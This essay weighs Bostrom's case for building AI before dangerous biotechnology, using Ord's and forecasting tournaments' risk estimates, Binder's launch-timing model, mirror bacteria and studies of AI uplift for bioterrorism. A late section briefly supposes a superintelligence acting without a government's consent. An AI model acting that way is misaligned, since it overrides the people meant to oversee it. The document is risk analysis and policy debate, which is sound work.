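In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that its makers fail to align with human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* objects that even this range looks too narrow, and that nobody may know the right order of magnitude. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord reviewed what had happened since the book and found that the risks from AI and pandemics had neither clearly risen nor clearly fallen.

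The 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts disagreed about AI also covered biology. The organisers kept questions about the worst biological catastrophes out of the main debate, because a written argument about how a pandemic might kill everyone could help someone cause one. Participants answered those questions in surveys, without giving reasons. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports the median answers for biology, and Rose Hadshar reports those for AI.

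| Who estimated | Outcome | AI | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3.3% |
| Tournament experts | A tenth of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | The same | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Tournament experts | Fewer than 5,000 people survive, by 2100 | 3% | 1% |
| Tournament superforecasters | The same | 0.38% | 0.01% |

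All of them rate AI as the greater danger, in most rows by a factor of roughly three or four. The exception is the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk, which is 38 times as high for AI. A plausible reason is that an epidemic slows as people isolate themselves and might never reach the most remote communities.

The tournament's expert figures for biology come from very few people. Fourteen specialists entered, eight of them graduate students, and only seven answered the final survey. Williams warns that the organisers recruited some experts because they already studied existential risk. The specialists' answers are also hard to reconcile. The median specialist gave an engineered pathogen a 10 per cent chance of killing more than 1 per cent of humanity, yet expected no biological weapon to kill as many as 100,000 people by 2050. Different end dates explain some of the gap. Williams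 suggests that the specialists may also have been considering scenarios that the narrower questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

Past accuracy gives no reason to prefer either group's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Both groups could also be far too worried. Fodor (2020) argued that Ord greatly overestimated the danger from AI and from engineered pandemics, and Hadshar lists Fodor's own estimate for AI as 0.0005 per cent (1 in 200,000) by 2120.

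*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a new panel in May and June 2026. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2 per cent if AI improved slowly until 2030, and 10 per cent if it improved rapidly enough to match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. In the rapid case, they put the risk of that many deaths from all causes together at 15 per cent. That leaves about 5 points for pandemics, nuclear war and everything else, although medians don't subtract exactly.

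Comparisons like these also involve some double counting. If terrorists used an AI to design a pathogen, a forecaster could count the result under AI or under biology. Ord never specified which kinds of AI disaster his 1 in 10 included. The overlap affects Bostrom's argument because a biological danger that exists only because of AI is no reason to build AI sooner.

### Mirror organisms

In December 2024, two years after the tournament, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, a danger that few of the forecasters can have considered. These hypothetical organisms would be made of the mirror images of life's usual molecules. The scientists feared that such bacteria might get past the natural defences of people, animals and plants. Nobody could make one yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade.

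The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless new evidence showed that the organisms would be safe. Some of them had worked towards a mirror cell and had given up the goal. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, and the July 2026 US policy on dangerous pathogen research bars federal funding for mirror organisms. Researchers still disagree about where the restrictions should begin, because individual mirror molecules can't reproduce and may make useful drugs.

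The episode gives Bostrom some support. Most specialists had evidently overlooked a possible biological catastrophe, so there may be others, and the estimates in the table could be too low. But scientists noticed this danger at least ten years early and began to restrain themselves without help from advanced AI.

### Three dangers or one

Bostrom told UnHerd why he would prefer AI to arrive before very advanced synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology. If synthetic biology came first, it might kill everyone, and humanity would need luck to survive. It would need luck again when molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) arrived, and would then still face the chance of AI killing everyone. If AI comes first and goes well, he thought, it "will handle the biotech and nanotech risks", so humanity would face one great danger instead of three.

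Suppose, for illustration, that biology and nanotechnology each carry a 5 per cent risk of existential catastrophe and AI carries 10 per cent.

- If all three arrive with AI last, the total risk is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90), or 18.8 per cent.
- If AI comes first and removes the other two dangers, the total is 10 per cent.
- If AI comes first but only halves the other two, the total is 1 − (0.90 × 0.975 × 0.975), or 14.4 per cent.

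Developing AI first is safer in both cases, unless rushing makes AI itself too much more dangerous. If AI would remove the other dangers, developing it first remains safer until rushing raises AI's own risk from 10 to 18.8 per cent. If AI would only halve them, the limit is 14.6 per cent.

Published estimates justify much less haste. Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics, leaving out nanotechnology, give a total risk of 13 per cent if pandemics come first and 10 per cent if AI does. Rushing to develop AI first would therefore reduce the total only if the haste added less than three percentage points to the risk from AI. With the superforecasters' figures for extinction, the limit is about a hundredth of a percentage point.

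Nanotechnology provides half of the benefit in the illustration, and it is the most speculative of the three dangers. Nobody has yet built the machines Bostrom had in mind. In a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction from nanotechnology weapons by 2100 was 5 per cent, the same as for superintelligent AI. Ord did not give a separate figure for nanotechnology. He grouped it with permanent dystopias, aliens and microbes brought back from other planets, and put their combined risk at about 1 in 50.

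The illustration also assumes that AI is equally risky whether it comes first or last. Bostrom told UnHerd that the real choice is more complicated, because people need time to prepare for AI. If AI comes last, safety researchers might have several more decades. If that halved AI's risk to 5 per cent, the combined risk from all three technologies would be 14.3 per cent, still higher than the 10 per cent from developing AI first. But without nanotechnology, the risk from biology followed by the safer AI would be 9.75 per cent, slightly lower than with AI first.

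### How long can people wait?

Bostrom's argument treats each technology as a danger that humanity has to survive only once. Engineered pandemics are more like a danger that recurs every year, since someone could misuse the same laboratory methods in 2040 or in 2140. Damon Binder's 2021 timing model allows for this. According to Bostrom's summary, the model compares background risk, which accumulates, with the one-off risk of launching superintelligence.

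Binder assumed that a successful launch ends all other existential risk, that a failed one kills everyone, and that people want only to maximise the chance of a successful launch. Let *p* be the catastrophe probability at a given moment, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it each year, and *h* the yearly background risk. Waiting one more year then has two effects:

- It reduces the catastrophe probability by *r* × *p*.
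- It adds a chance *h* that something else destroys humanity first. This is a loss only if the launch would have succeeded, so the expected loss is *h* × (1 − *p*).

People should wait as long as the gain is larger than the loss. The two are equal when

*p* = *h* ÷ (*h* + *r*)

Anyone who starts with a higher risk should wait until it falls to this level. The table is based on an AI risk that starts at 10 per cent and falls at 5 per cent a year. The yearly figures come from spreading each published estimate evenly over the period it covers.

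| Background risk | Per year | Launch when AI's risk is | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.0001% | 0.003% | 165 years |
| Tournament experts, the same | 0.013% | 0.3% | 73 years |
| Ord, engineered pandemics | 0.034% | 0.7% | 54 years |
| Illustration | 0.1% | 2% | 33 years |
| Illustration | 0.3% | 5.7% | 11 years |
| Illustration | 1% | Already below 16.7% | None |

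Ord's estimates of the existential risk from every danger except AI combine to about 0.08 per cent a year, so even the illustrative 0.1 per cent is slightly higher than his total. A risk of 0.3 per cent a year would mean a 26 per cent chance of existential catastrophe each century.

One well-known estimate for biology happens to be exactly 0.3 per cent a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. Covid killed many times that number and was not an existential catastrophe, so using the estimate here would be a mistake.

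On these figures, background risk limits how long people should wait for safer AI, but it doesn't justify rushing. If background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, launching AI ten years earlier avoids a 1 per cent chance that humanity dies of something else first. If AI's own risk is 10 per cent, launching early makes humanity safer only if it raises AI risk by less than about 0.9 percentage points. With Ord's figure for engineered pandemics, the limit is about 0.3 points.

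The case for launching early is stronger if safety work is failing. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent and AI's risk falling by 1 per cent a year instead of 5, the best wait is about ten years. If AI's risk falls by only half a per cent a year, waiting gains nothing. Bostrom's life-expectancy models show a similar pattern, but they also count every ordinary death during the wait as a loss, so the best wait in them is usually much shorter.

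In Binder's model, a permanent block is worse than even a very dangerous launch if background risk never drops below some fixed level, because something will eventually destroy humanity anyway. At a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, civilisation has a 37 per cent chance of lasting the thousand years that Bostrom thought unlikely. At Ord's 0.08 per cent, the chance is a little under half.

But the risk need not stay constant. Ord hopes for what he calls existential security, a state in which treaties and institutions have lowered the risk and keep it low. He thinks people could make substantial progress towards it over several decades. If they can do this without advanced AI, waiting a very long time becomes much less dangerous.

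A government may also base its estimate of the background risk on its own chances of survival rather than humanity's. One that fears nuclear attack might put the yearly chance of its destruction at 1 per cent. On the table's assumptions, it would then launch AI immediately, although humanity as a whole should wait for decades. Binder noted that publishing a new safety method could therefore increase the danger to everyone, if it made AI just safe enough for such a government to launch it.

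### AI could make biology more dangerous first

Bostrom's argument depends on AI reducing the danger from biology, but AI may increase that danger first. In the institute's epidemic survey, the experts' median estimate rose from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent a year if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most of them expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

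*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reaches a similar result by another method. It combines historical cases with expert judgment to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. If AI gave more science graduates the necessary skills and helped them plan, that chance might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent. The report estimates that this increase would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, a terrible disaster but far from extinction.

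A later experiment pointed to a smaller effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The models made no significant difference. Afterwards, 65 forecasters reconsidered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The median would rise to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence about the far more capable models people use now.

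Bostrom accepts much of this. In his 2026 paper he writes that systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make new and deadlier biological weapons. If death rates change sharply around that time, he thinks they are more likely to rise than fall. But he takes this as a reason to keep any pause at that stage short, because a pause would leave the world with AI that helps attackers but not the stronger AI that could defend it.

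This reply has some force, because halting new models would not remove the dangerous abilities that already exist. If today's AI made Ord's yearly risk from engineered pandemics five times as high, the best wait in Binder's model would fall from 54 years to 22. That would still be no reason to accept a more dangerous launch.

The experts on the 2026 panel also don't seem to expect AI to largely remove the other dangers. In the slow scenario, they attributed roughly 30 per cent of all catastrophic risk to AI. With AI's risk at 2 per cent, that implies a total of nearly 7 per cent, including about 5 points from other causes. The rapid scenario also implies about 5 points from other causes. If most of the experts believed that advanced AI would largely remove the danger from biology, the figure for the rapid scenario should be clearly lower. This is a rough inference, since it combines medians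 from separate questions and the rapid scenario includes futures in which AI goes badly.

### Defences that don't need superintelligence

Even if advanced AI could protect people from engineered pandemics, cheaper methods might provide most of that protection. Experts in the epidemic survey estimated that the yearly risk would rise to 1.25 per cent if AI gave half of all non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill. Two precautions together lowered their estimate to 0.4 per cent, close to where it had started. AI companies would keep their leading models private and make their safeguards harder to bypass, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

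Ord is hopeful about two other defences. Laboratories can now read all the genetic material in a sample of waste water or air, and could detect a new pathogen by its exponential growth, perhaps before anyone had symptoms. Better ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could make indoor air much safer. During the covid pandemic, surprisingly few people caught the virus on planes, which Ord credits largely to the filtered air. These methods work against unknown diseases, require little of the public and reduce ordinary colds and flu. Research on them also does little to help an attacker.

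Vaccine development has improved too. Several covid vaccines were ready within a year, although new vaccines had usually taken many years and experts had expected one for covid to take at least two. Specialised AI can speed up such work without being able to do everything a person can. Biologists knew the structures of about 50,000 proteins when Ord wrote his book, and DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of 200 million.

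In his 2024 talk, Ord also saw a chance that governments could ban advanced AI agents while people still benefited from advanced systems that only answered questions. Companies have since turned their language models into agents, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so a ban would now take away something that already exists.

Someone on Bostrom's side can answer that most of the defences have been proposed but not put in place. Many biosecurity specialists had expected a burst of spending after covid, followed by neglect, but according to Ord even the burst never came. He found British spending on defence against future pandemics disappointing and American spending even worse. He also thought the World Health Organization and its American counterpart had performed poorly, and that countries cooperated for only a few months before politics divided them. A superintelligence might invent defences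 against weapons that nobody has foreseen, and might help governments work together.

That answer depends on political will as much as technology. A government that won't pay for air filters may not follow a superintelligence's advice to install them. If the system could act without the government's consent, that would create a different danger. Filters and DNA screening are worth having whichever technology comes first, and by lowering background risk, they give people more time to make AI safe.

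### Slowing biology instead of hurrying AI

People can make AI arrive before dangerous biology by speeding up AI or by slowing the biology. Slowing the biology produces the order Bostrom wants without making AI riskier. He allowed for this when he told UnHerd that people should ask, "on the margin", which technologies to accelerate and which to delay.

Scientists have restrained biology before, as they did with recombinant DNA in 1974 and are now doing with mirror organisms. Governments can restrain it too, as the United States has done by banning funding for dangerous pathogen research. These restrictions leave most of medicine unaffected. Patients lose very little from a rule against creating mirror bacteria, but they could lose a great deal from a ban on advanced AI if Bostrom is right about what AI could do for medicine.

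However, rules mostly restrain people who are willing to follow them. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The median specialist in the 2022 tournament expected that experts would suspect ten or eleven countries of having such programmes by 2050, and the median superforecaster expected seven. Many forecasters doubted that the weapons would be much use to a state, because nobody can control where an epidemic spreads. Ord worries more about individuals. Very few people want to cause a pandemic, but more people become able to as the methods get easier, which raises the chance that one of them wants to.

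Biology may also be harder to police than AI. Inspectors can look for the huge data centres that train leading models, while a biology laboratory fits in a few rooms and looks the same whether its purpose is good or bad. Governments could therefore stop advanced AI but fail to stop dangerous biology, which is the outcome Bostrom fears. They could regulate the sale of synthetic DNA, much as they could regulate chip factories to control AI, but this would work only if nearly every DNA supplier took part.

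### Would a world that blocked AI leave biology alone?

Bostrom's scenario assumes that biotechnology would keep advancing in a society hostile enough to stop AI permanently, but it might not. People who had permanently rejected one powerful technology would probably be suspicious of others, and Europeans' long resistance to GM crops shows that biotechnology can provoke the same hostility. Biologists also increasingly rely on AI, so their progress would slow without it.

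But attitudes to the two technologies can differ. The Trump administration restricted dangerous pathogen research while opposing more oversight of AI, and another government could do the reverse. MIRI's proposed treaty would stop general AI but permit specialised systems, so biologists could keep using many of their best tools. Those tools would help people design vaccines and, to some extent, weapons.

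A cautious society would still be safer than the one Bostrom imagined. If it halved a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait in Binder's model would rise from 33 years to 46. But a permanent block lasts much longer than that, and people would have to stay careful about biology throughout, including in countries that had never feared AI.
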